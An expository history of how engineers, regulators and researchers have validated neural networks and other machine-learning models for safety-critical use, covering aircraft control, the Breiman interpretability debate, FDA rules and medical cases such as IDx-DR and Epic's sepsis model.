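Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, saw a potential market in assessing neural networks. But if a system failed under conditions for which the company had certified it, the company's reputation would suffer and the company might be liable (Fischer, 1997, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*). It therefore paid for a project with Aston University in Birmingham to work out how its software assessors could judge a network.

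Nabney and colleagues describe a method that checks both how developers built a network and how well it performs. Developers have to control the training data as they would any other project document, because the data is in effect part of the program. They also record the random numbers used to start the training so that others can repeat it. They train the network several times from different starting points and compare it with simpler models.

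The team tried the method on two systems. Questar, from Oxford University and Oxford Instruments, classified a sleeping patient's brain waves second by second. It analysed a night's sleep in 10 seconds, where a person needed about an hour. The assessors praised the testing, which included 7,200 samples and showed that Questar agreed with a manual analysis as well as a second expert did. But the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project, and had never asked doctors how serious each kind of mistake would be. The assessors also found that Questar tended to classify unfamiliar data as "wakefulness" without warning the doctor that the data was unfamiliar. The developers had tried to calculate a margin of error for each answer, but the margins were unreliable on new data.

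The other system was an early prototype for controlling a car engine. Engine computers look up ignition timing and fuel volume in tables that engineers fill in by experiment, and estimate the values between entries by linear interpolation. The network was meant to replace this with a smooth surface. The assessors found that the developers had not ranked their objectives, although smooth driving, fuel economy and low emissions can conflict, and had assumed without checking that measurement errors were equally large under all conditions.

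Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors could check a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. The case studies support this for finding faults in a development process, and the lead engineers on both systems found the assessment useful. But the studies give no evidence about very rare failures. Even if Questar's 7,200 samples had been independent and it had made no errors on them, they could have shown only that its error rate was below about one in 2,400. Doctors used Questar as an aid to diagnosis, so it could be useful even with a much higher error rate.

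### Limiting the damage a network can do

Designers who could not prove a network was safe could still limit its effect on the rest of the system. The simplest way was to have the network advise a person, who made the decision. This works only if the person has the time and information to reject bad advice.

A conventional monitoring program can also check the network's output before anything acts on it. If the output would open a valve to 90% when the safe range at the current pressure is 20% to 60%, the monitor limits the opening to 60% or switches control to a simpler system. Developers can write the monitor as ordinary software with ordinary requirements because it only has to detect dangerous settings, not find the best one.

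A monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the network gives a dangerous output less than once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses fewer than one such output in 1,000. Together they should fail less than once in a million hours. Engineers could support the first figure with about 3,000 hours of failure-free running, and the second by feeding the monitor about 3,000 dangerous outputs and confirming that it stops them all. But the calculation assumes that the monitor catches the network's real failures as reliably as the engineers' artificial ones. If a broken pressure gauge misleads both the network and the monitor, they will fail together.

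Another safeguard is to detect unfamiliar inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed a way of doing this in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), using a network that monitored the flow of oil through pipelines. The method estimates how densely the training examples cover the region around a new input x:

density(x) = [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − x_N)] / N,

where x₁ to x_N are the training inputs and K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two inputs are close. If the density is below a chosen threshold, the system warns the operator or ignores the network's answer.

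Checking each measurement separately would miss some gaps in the training data. A network's training data might cover an engine at low speed with a light load and at high speed with a heavy load. High speed with a light load is within the range of both measurements but far from any training example, so the network's output there is little more than a guess. A density estimate would reveal this gap, but not a wrong answer in a well-covered region or a change in something the sensors do not measure.

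The last safeguard is to freeze the weights before use, for much the same reason that the Institute of Medicine wanted developers to lock a molecular signature. A network that continues to learn may begin to make errors on cases it handled correctly during testing. Freezing prevents this, but it also stops the network from adapting to damage, an ability that was one of the main attractions of networks for aircraft.

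### NASA's F-15

NASA used several of these safeguards on a modified F-15 fighter at its Dryden research centre in California. In 1999 the aircraft flew with networks that engineers had trained on the ground and then frozen. The networks estimated how strongly the aircraft would respond to each control at a given speed and height. Flight computers usually take such figures from tables, so engineers could compare the networks' estimates with the tables at as many points as they liked before takeoff.

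NASA then tried a network that learned in flight. At first its estimates had no effect on the controls, so engineers could study its behaviour without depending on it. A later design did act on the controls. In simplified form, it added a correction to the commands of a more conventional controller:

correction = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

change in wᵢ per second = g × (error × fᵢ − k × |error| × wᵢ).

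Each f is a quantity calculated from measurements such as speed and rate of turn. The error is the difference between the motion the pilot asked for and the aircraft's actual motion. In normal flight the error is small and the weights hardly change. If a control surface jams, the error grows and the weights adjust until the correction cancels as much of the error as possible. The constant g sets the speed of learning, and the term with k pulls the weights back towards zero so they do not grow without limit.

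Engineers cannot use a held-out test to check the weights such a network would use after an accident, because those weights do not exist until the accident happens. NASA instead limited the harm the network could do. It ran the learning software on a separate research computer, restricted the commands the software could send, and made sure the aircraft could return to its conventional controls. Professional test pilots flew the aircraft under restricted conditions.

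John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported the most demanding test in 2007. Software held one of the aircraft's two horizontal tail surfaces still to simulate a jam, and pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network. The network generally improved the aircraft's response when the pilot raised or lowered the nose. But when pilots tried to control its roll, they tended to overcorrect, and the aircraft rocked from side to side. Limiting individual commands cannot rule out this kind of oscillation, because it arises when the pilot's and aircraft's responses to each other are mistimed.

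The flights showed that engineers could test a learning network in a real aircraft without making the aircraft's safety depend on it. They left open whether the network would help an airline crew after an accident, and a research programme flies far too few hours to measure a failure rate of one in a million. When NASA returned to adaptive control a few years later, on an F/A-18, it chose simple controllers with few adjustable values, partly because they would be easier to verify.

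### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York tried to state what a developer would have to prove before a network could do more than advise. They set this out as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Their overall goal depends on four others.

| What the developer must show | Possible support | Remaining difficulty |
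|---|---|---|
| The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it | Analysis of its structure and weights | Its behaviour is spread across all the weights |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even as it learns | Limits on what learning can change | New examples can make it forget old ones |
| It tolerates faulty inputs (optional in some uses) | Detection and suppression of such inputs | Somebody has to define which inputs are valid |
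| It never produces a hazardous output | Bounds or a monitor | Somebody has to identify every hazard |

Kurd and Kelly judged that networks had stayed in advisory roles because developers had produced "no convincing safety arguments". They thought better test scores would not change this, and that varying a network's inputs and watching its outputs would not either, because that still treats the network as a black box. They wanted networks built so that each part had a meaning an engineer could analyse, and accepted that this might reduce performance somewhat.

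Nabney and colleagues were more optimistic because they thought of a network as a statistical model. They argued that safety cases usually limit the probability of failure, so a model that produces probabilities might even have an advantage. This argument is reasonable where one failure in a few thousand uses is tolerable and testers can measure that rate. But aviation requires such low failure rates for its most critical systems that there will never be enough test data to confirm them, so Kurd and Kelly's demand for some other kind of evidence is hard to avoid. As late as 2019, Hessami and Sutherland wrote in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that engineers considered it impossible to prove networks acceptably safe for controlling vehicles or industrial processes.

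### Aviation rules in 2026

Regulators have since begun to define evidence that could replace traceable code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it requires developers to document each step from the raw data through every training run to the finished model, so that an auditor can trace a fault to its source even though no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Developers must also test the model on independent data from the conditions in which it will operate, and show that transferring it to the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour. Finally, they must put a numerical limit on how much worse it could perform on new data. The same arithmetic as before applies if that limit rests only on test cases.

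EASA has therefore kept networks out of functions where a failure would be most dangerous. It said it would at first accept only models trained before use on labelled examples, and none in components at the two most critical levels. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began with frozen models and low-risk uses. One of its first cases was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. A failure would have minor consequences at worst, and the FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be required for the network.

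EASA published its first proposed AI rules on November 10, 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that a person put "in the loop" needs a workable role, including training and a way to override the system. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

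In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on more autonomous systems, including some that would operate with no person present. The guidance is exploratory and does not permit anyone to fly such systems.

The industry standard on how manufacturers can comply is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019 and opened a draft for comment in August 2025, aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. A study of how the standard might extend to reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

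## The dispute over whether accurate prediction is enough, 2001 to 2026

Aviation regulators wanted more from a neural network than a good test score. Most academic statisticians of the 1990s also wanted more than accurate predictions from a statistical model, and trusted one largely because it looked like a plausible account of how the data arose. In 2001 Leo Breiman of the University of California, Berkeley, told them to judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. Doctors, philosophers and lawmakers later joined the argument he started.

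### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman drew on thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. Breiman had seven years of data, with more than 450 weather measurements for each day. He fitted formulas to the first five years and tested them on the last two, but they gave too many false alarms and the project failed.

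In another project, the agency wanted to identify compounds containing chlorine without paying a chemist to study each one's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of its fragments). Breiman used 25,000 compounds to build a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. On 5,000 other compounds, the tree correctly classified 95% of those with chlorine and 95% of those without. When he described the method to a statistician friend, the first question he got was, "What's the model for the data?"

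Breiman thought his profession asked that question too often. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a formula plus random noise had produced their data, fitted the formula, and drew conclusions from its weights. The other 2%, along with many computer scientists and engineers, treated the process behind the data as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted new cases well.

The usual checks on a formula were weak. When Breiman simulated data with seven variables and a curved relationship, standard tests did not reject a straight-line formula until the curvature was extreme. Several formulas can therefore pass the checks and give different accounts of the same data. An analyst who picks 5 predictors out of 30 has 142,506 possible sets, and many usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting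 accounts of one event.

His main example of the second culture was the random forest, which he had developed. The computer grows perhaps a hundred decision trees, each on a random resample of the training data, and considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each branch. The trees then vote. If three trees are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 10.4% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). Real trees share many errors, and the random choices help reduce this overlap.

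| Test data | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten zip code digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow the votes of a hundred trees.

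He also argued that a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to what matters. To show this, he analysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, using 19 facts about each patient.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Assume that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 facts | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, facts 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, fact 12 only | 15.7% |
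| Random forest, all 19 facts | 12.3% |

Facts 7 and 11 had looked the most important in the full regression, but a formula that used only those two did worse than assuming that everyone survives. The forest identified facts 12 and 17 as important, and these carried nearly the same information. This is a strong argument against inferring reasons from a formula that nobody has tested on new cases. It is a weaker argument for opaque models, because the simplest formula, the regression on fact 12 alone, made only about five more errors in 155 than the forest. The forest may have been most useful for suggesting which fact to use in that regression.

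### The replies of Cox and Efron

The journal printed several replies with the paper. David Cox of Oxford, who had invented one of the standard medical models that Breiman criticized, accepted "somewhat against the grain" that a black box is sometimes better. His examples were short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings, where the next case closely resembles the past ones. But people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the past data. Cox mentioned the future course of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10%. Those data contain no test cases for such questions, so an analyst needs some understanding of the underlying process.

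Breiman agreed with Cox about these cases but objected to using only models that describe a process. Cox's point applies to more than epidemics, since the pneumonia researchers in Pittsburgh faced the same problem when they used hospital records to predict how patients would do at home.

Bradley Efron of Stanford wrote that the paper looked at first glance like an argument "against parsimony and scientific insight". He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, since researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method. He added that complicated methods are harder to criticize. Efron thought that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. It is enough for a post office, which is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical studies are done to find causes.

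Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists accept relativity although it is harder to understand than Newton's laws. The comparison does little to support his case, because physicists can use relativity to predict what happens in conditions nobody has observed, whereas a random forest that predicts a quantity averages outcomes from its training data and so can never predict a value above the highest one in that data.

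The dispute was still unsettled twenty years later. The statistician Robert Kass, in *The Two Cultures*, still thought that Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalled his first impression that Breiman was trying to distinguish models that describe data from models of what causes them, although Breiman did not use the word "cause".

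### Where the preference for prediction came from

Many people outside academic statistics had worked Breiman's way for decades before he presented himself as a rebel. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces this approach to the Cold War, when the US military and intelligence agencies paid company and university laboratories to classify images and signals. One was Philco's, where Laveen Kanal trained his tank classifiers. By the late 1960s, most researchers in pattern recognition did not much care whether a neural network resembled a brain, as long as it classified correctly.

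Some practitioners chose this position deliberately and could defend it. In 1962 John Tukey of Princeton and Bell Labs called for a science of data analysis that would seek "scope and usefulness rather than security". In Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik worked on data with so many variables that attempts to model their source failed. He later described the choice as one between being a realist, who wants a model that matches the law of nature behind the data, and an instrumentalist, who wants only a function that predicts well. Vapnik chose instrumentalism and brought that approach to Bell Labs in the 1990s.

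Jones also argues that the success of combined models, such as random forests, made it acceptable to use models that people could not explain. In 2009, a combination of many models won Netflix's $1 million prize for predicting customers' film ratings. In his view, this acceptance allowed neural networks to return from about 2012. It may have helped, but users would probably have adopted neural networks anyway because they were much more accurate.

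### The comparison with drugs

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors had always relied on results they could not explain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without knowing why it works. Treatments based on plausible explanations, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and surrounding tissue on the theory that this would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and more of them developed the disease and died than in the control group.

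London concluded that a blanket preference for simple models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". But he wanted regulators to restrict each model to the tasks on which testers had validated it, much as they approve drugs for specific uses, and he wanted trials to compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma used reliabilism to reach a similar view in 2021. They added that a reliable output gives a doctor good reason to believe a diagnosis but does not determine what to do about it. For example, a patient may reasonably refuse an operation that a perfectly reliable program recommends.

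In the same year, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam objected to the usual substitute for understanding a classifier, an explanation that a second program generates afterward. For an X-ray, the explanation is often a heat map of the areas that most influenced the answer. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant, and will tend to assume it was signs of pneumonia. They recommended thorough validation at several sites instead, and thought explanations were more useful to developers looking for faults than to doctors treating a patient.

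### How far the comparison holds

A randomized trial can show that a treatment or a classifier helps patients even if no one can explain why it works. TAILORx, a trial whose results allowed many women to avoid chemotherapy, provided this kind of evidence for a gene signature.

Results for a drug carry over to new hospitals more easily than results for a classifier, because a pill contains the same molecule everywhere, while a classifier's input depends on local scanners, stains and record-keeping. MammaPrint's laboratory shifted patients' scores by changing a solution. Antibiotics are a partial exception among drugs, because bacteria evolve resistance to them. A drug also acts directly on the body, whereas a classifier helps only if someone acts on its answer, and radiologists could ignore a correct mark on a mammogram.

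Drugs also differ from classifiers in that they have a dose. If the effect grows when researchers increase the dose, that is evidence that the drug causes it. Doctors can also start with a small dose and watch for side effects. A classifier's threshold can be adjusted too, but this only exchanges missed cases for false alarms.

Doctors also know useful things about drugs whose mechanisms they do not fully understand. They do not know exactly how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it and that too much in the blood is poisonous, so they take extra care with kidney patients and measure blood levels. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which patients a new classifier will fail. London could reply that background knowledge is a poor guide to whether drugs work, since about nine in ten that enter human trials never win approval. Such knowledge still helps doctors anticipate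 harm.

The comparison also sets a standard that few medical classifiers meet. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the FDA had links to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission.

### Whether a classifier can do without theory

People also use background knowledge to build and test a classifier, even one that seems to learn from data alone. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, criticizes scientists and philosophers who describe machine learning as "theory-free". Generalizing from past cases to new ones requires assumptions about how the two are alike. People supply these when they define the problem, choose the data, design and train the model, and decide how to evaluate it. Andrews argues that if they ignore their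 assumptions, they may mistake an accident of the data for a discovery.

Breiman's own success fits this account. His chlorine tree used questions selected from 1,500 that he had designed after studying how chlorine appears in mass spectra. The ovarian cancer test shows the danger, since one of the signals that separated the samples could not have come from a protein, and recognizing this required some knowledge of physics.

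Andrews argues against relying on a test score alone, because somebody has to judge whether the test cases resemble the ones that matter. This argument does not show that opaque models are unreliable.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. Like Ghassemi and colleagues, she distrusted after-the-fact explanations. If an explanation always agreed with the black box, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agreed in only 90% of cases, it would be wrong about one person in ten, and those people could not know that theirs was wrong.

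Her best-known example concerned COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 facts, so a typing error in one of them may go unnoticed. Rudin and her colleagues found a rule that predicted new arrests about as well on data from Florida:

- predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
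- predict an arrest if the person has more than three earlier offences;
- otherwise predict no arrest.

A defendant can check every fact this rule uses and dispute the use of age or sex. Equal accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because both methods were wrong about a third of the time. A complex model has little to gain when the data contain so little information about the outcome.

Rudin used the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally accurate models, to support the opposite conclusion from Breiman's. He had argued that none of these models should be trusted as a description of nature. She argued that, with so many, at least one is probably simple enough to read. Both arguments can be right, because a readable model lets people see how it reached a decision even if it does not show them how the world works.

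Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, turned London's phrase against him by arguing that preferring the black box may itself be a "lethal prejudice". They reasoned that patients benefit only through what doctors do with a model's output, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand and use well may save more lives.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

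London and Rudin would have little to argue about if readable models were always as accurate as opaque ones. Breiman's comparison made the gap in accuracy look large because it set forests against single trees, which are weak readable models. In his reply to Breiman, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described a stronger one, a scorecard he had built with 27 items and 162 weights. On the test accounts, it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights.

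Hoadley did not claim that this would happen with every dataset. A lender could use his scorecard to add up an applicant's points but could learn little from any one weight about why people repay, because only one of the 162 weights differed reliably from zero by the usual statistical test.

Later comparisons mostly support him on data that fit in a table. Caruana's readable pneumonia model matched random forests. In a much broader test published in 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven readable methods of the same general type with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

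The evidence is less favourable for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. In 2019 Rudin's group presented a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph, such as a wing, with similar parts of training photographs. It was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was based on. The readability of such networks is also doubtful. Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2022 that explanations of this kind made people more likely to believe the network's answers, even wrong ones.

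### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation might be worth having, despite its drawbacks, if it helped users notice mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in 2021 by asking people to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. Some participants could see the formula's weights, while others saw only its answers. Those who saw the weights of a short formula were better at predicting its answers. But seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the formula's large errors, such as its estimate for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

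A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues is closer to medical practice. They gave 457 American clinicians the X-rays and records of patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the AI diagnoses came from deliberately faulty models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers also showed heat maps to a randomly chosen group of the clinicians, and the faulty models' maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

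| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Faulty model | −11.3 points |
| Faulty model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the faulty model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the clinicians had not known that AI models could have such systematic faults, so training might improve the result.

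Better explanations may help doctors more. In 2025 Tirtha Chanda and colleagues tested a system that names the visible features behind its diagnosis of a skin lesion, as a dermatologist would. With these explanations, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate than with the AI's diagnosis alone. An earlier study by the same group found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence but not their accuracy. Neither study focused on whether doctors would notice a systematic fault in the AI, which is the benefit Rudin most wants from readable models.

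The pneumonia model, whose curves revealed several suspicious patterns, is still the best example of that benefit. Caruana's team could study the whole model at leisure with doctors' help, while Jabbour's clinicians saw one patient at a time. Readability therefore seems more useful for checking a model before anyone relies on it than for catching its mistakes at the bedside. After-the-fact explanations may be less useful for such checks, since Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that they often failed to reveal a shortcut unless the person looking already suspected it.

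### Independent review in US law

American law gives developers a practical reason to care about this dispute. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. The FDA interprets the exemption's four conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision without replacing it, and let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

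The first condition rules out every classifier that reads mammograms or Pap smears, even if people can understand how it works. For other software, the FDA recommends that developers disclose in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the training data and the validation results. The software should also show which facts about the patient were relevant and which were missing. Developers may use machine learning and do not have to publish the model's weights.

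In one of the FDA's examples, an imaginary program reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and published a summary of its performance. The FDA still counts it as a device, because the developers did not adequately disclose its inputs or describe the training and validation data, and did not show which variables had most influenced a recommendation. The FDA thus expects doctors to see both how well the model has performed and something like the reasons for its recommendations.

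Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. A program like Baxt's network for heart attacks would be a device. MYCIN might come closer to an exemption, since the FDA does not intend to regulate some programs that recommend a specific antibiotic, but meningitis is an emergency. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA used to consider urgency under the third condition, so its overall approach has not changed. The FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

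Software that meets all four conditions can be sold without the FDA checking its accuracy, so the exemption in effect relies on doctors to check it. The FDA warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study showed how strong it can be. The X-ray program they used would not have qualified for the exemption, but a doctor reading a list of influential variables may find a systematic fault just as hard to spot.

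## Which practices carried over to deep and general-purpose models, 2012 to 2026

Under the FDA's reading of the Cures Act, all software that analyses medical images still counts as a device, and deep networks first made a large difference in image analysis. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto entered a network with 60 million weights in the yearly ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Most researchers in image recognition soon switched to deep networks.

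A deep network that reads X-rays is harder to explain than Baxt's small network for diagnosing heart attacks, but people can test it in much the same way because it does one job, its developers can freeze it, and clinics see new patients every day on whom it can be tested. These conditions rarely hold for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from much of the text on the internet and respond to almost any request.

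### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR, a program from an Iowa company, analyzes photographs of the retina taken in a family doctor's office and determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a specialist looking at the photographs first.

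Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a diagnostic program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The company locked the program before the trial and discussed its targets, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, with the FDA in advance. The clinics' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. An independent reading centre supplied the ground truth from better evidence than the program had: stereo photographs that were taken by certified photographers and covered more than twice as much of the retina, and scans of the retina's thickness.

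The program flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 others. After a statistical adjustment, mainly for extra patients recruited because their diabetes was poorly controlled, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The estimated sensitivity was above the target, but its 95% interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be somewhat below the target.

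An almost identical program had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Experts had judged that dataset from the same flat photographs that the program read, so disease visible only in better pictures could not count as a miss. The trial's stricter ground truth probably explains only part of the ten-point drop in sensitivity. Abràmoff and colleagues name two other likely reasons: clinic staff took poorer photographs than experienced photographers do, and the trial's patients were less selected than those in laboratory studies.

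The program also had a reject option. It rejected the photographs of 33 of 852 people as too poor to judge, and ten of those 33 had the disease. If a clinic also refers all 33 to a specialist, it catches 183 of 208 cases, or 88%. Among the 500 participants recruited in the ordinary way, 19% had the disease, and at that rate about 69% of the program's referrals would be correct. A patient referred by mistake gets an eye examination that most people with diabetes should be having anyway.

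But the program looks for only one disease. Eleven participants had a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program passed six of them. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the sign.

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, through the De Novo route. It was the first AI system authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its maker says that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, and the company also accepts contractual liability for it, which few others do. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on a method for finding signs of the disease in photographs, cites a randomized trial in which every young person offered this kind of screening completed it, compared with 22% of those who had to arrange a visit to a specialist. Nobody has yet shown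 that fewer patients lose their sight as a result, but the system clearly reaches people who would otherwise go unexamined.

### Changing a locked model

A locked model becomes outdated when cameras change or better training data become available. The maker of IDx-DR later wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new prospective study that the company ran on this version at eight primary care sites in 2023, using a plan it had registered publicly and discussed with the FDA.

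Repeating a trial for every small improvement would be slow, so in December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes before a company makes them. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes each change, how it will retrain and test the model, and what could go wrong. The FDA finished its guidance on these plans for AI devices in 2024. For example, a company might plan to photograph 300 patients with both its current camera and a new one, and to support the new one only if sensitivity stays above 85%. If the FDA accepts the plan and the test succeeds, the company can make the change without a new application.

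The company still fixes each version before testing it, as the Institute of Medicine wanted for molecular signatures. But the FDA now judges the company's plan for changes in advance and relies on the company to carry it out. The plan must list specific changes, so it does not let a device keep learning from its patients without limit.

Few devices have had a trial like IDx-DR's. John Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that, of the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices, only 53 (about 8%) described a prospective study, and nearly half did not state what kind of study the maker had done. Shroff's 2026 count, based on links to registered trials, was lower still. Companies may have given the FDA evidence that neither count includes, but hospitals cannot weigh that evidence when choosing a device if they have not seen it. The methods that earned trust in the 1990s still work for deep networks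 in medicine, but most makers do not have to use them.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Some hospital software avoids even this review. Epic Systems, whose programs hold the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals started using it even though the FDA had not assessed its accuracy. The model was a logistic regression, a formula a person can read, but Epic kept it secret. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

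In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alarm for 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

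Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment, while the Michigan researchers used clinical signs. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but did not use the definition that matters to patients.

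The model could also rely on doctors' own suspicions, because its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. An alarm that follows such an order may be correct without giving the doctor any new information. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the AUC was 0.62 for scores calculated before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

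Hospitals also could not rely on each other's results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

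Epic replaced its sepsis model in 2022 with a combination of many decision trees, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis and adjusted to each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems after those systems installed the new model. For comparison, they set the model's threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

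| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

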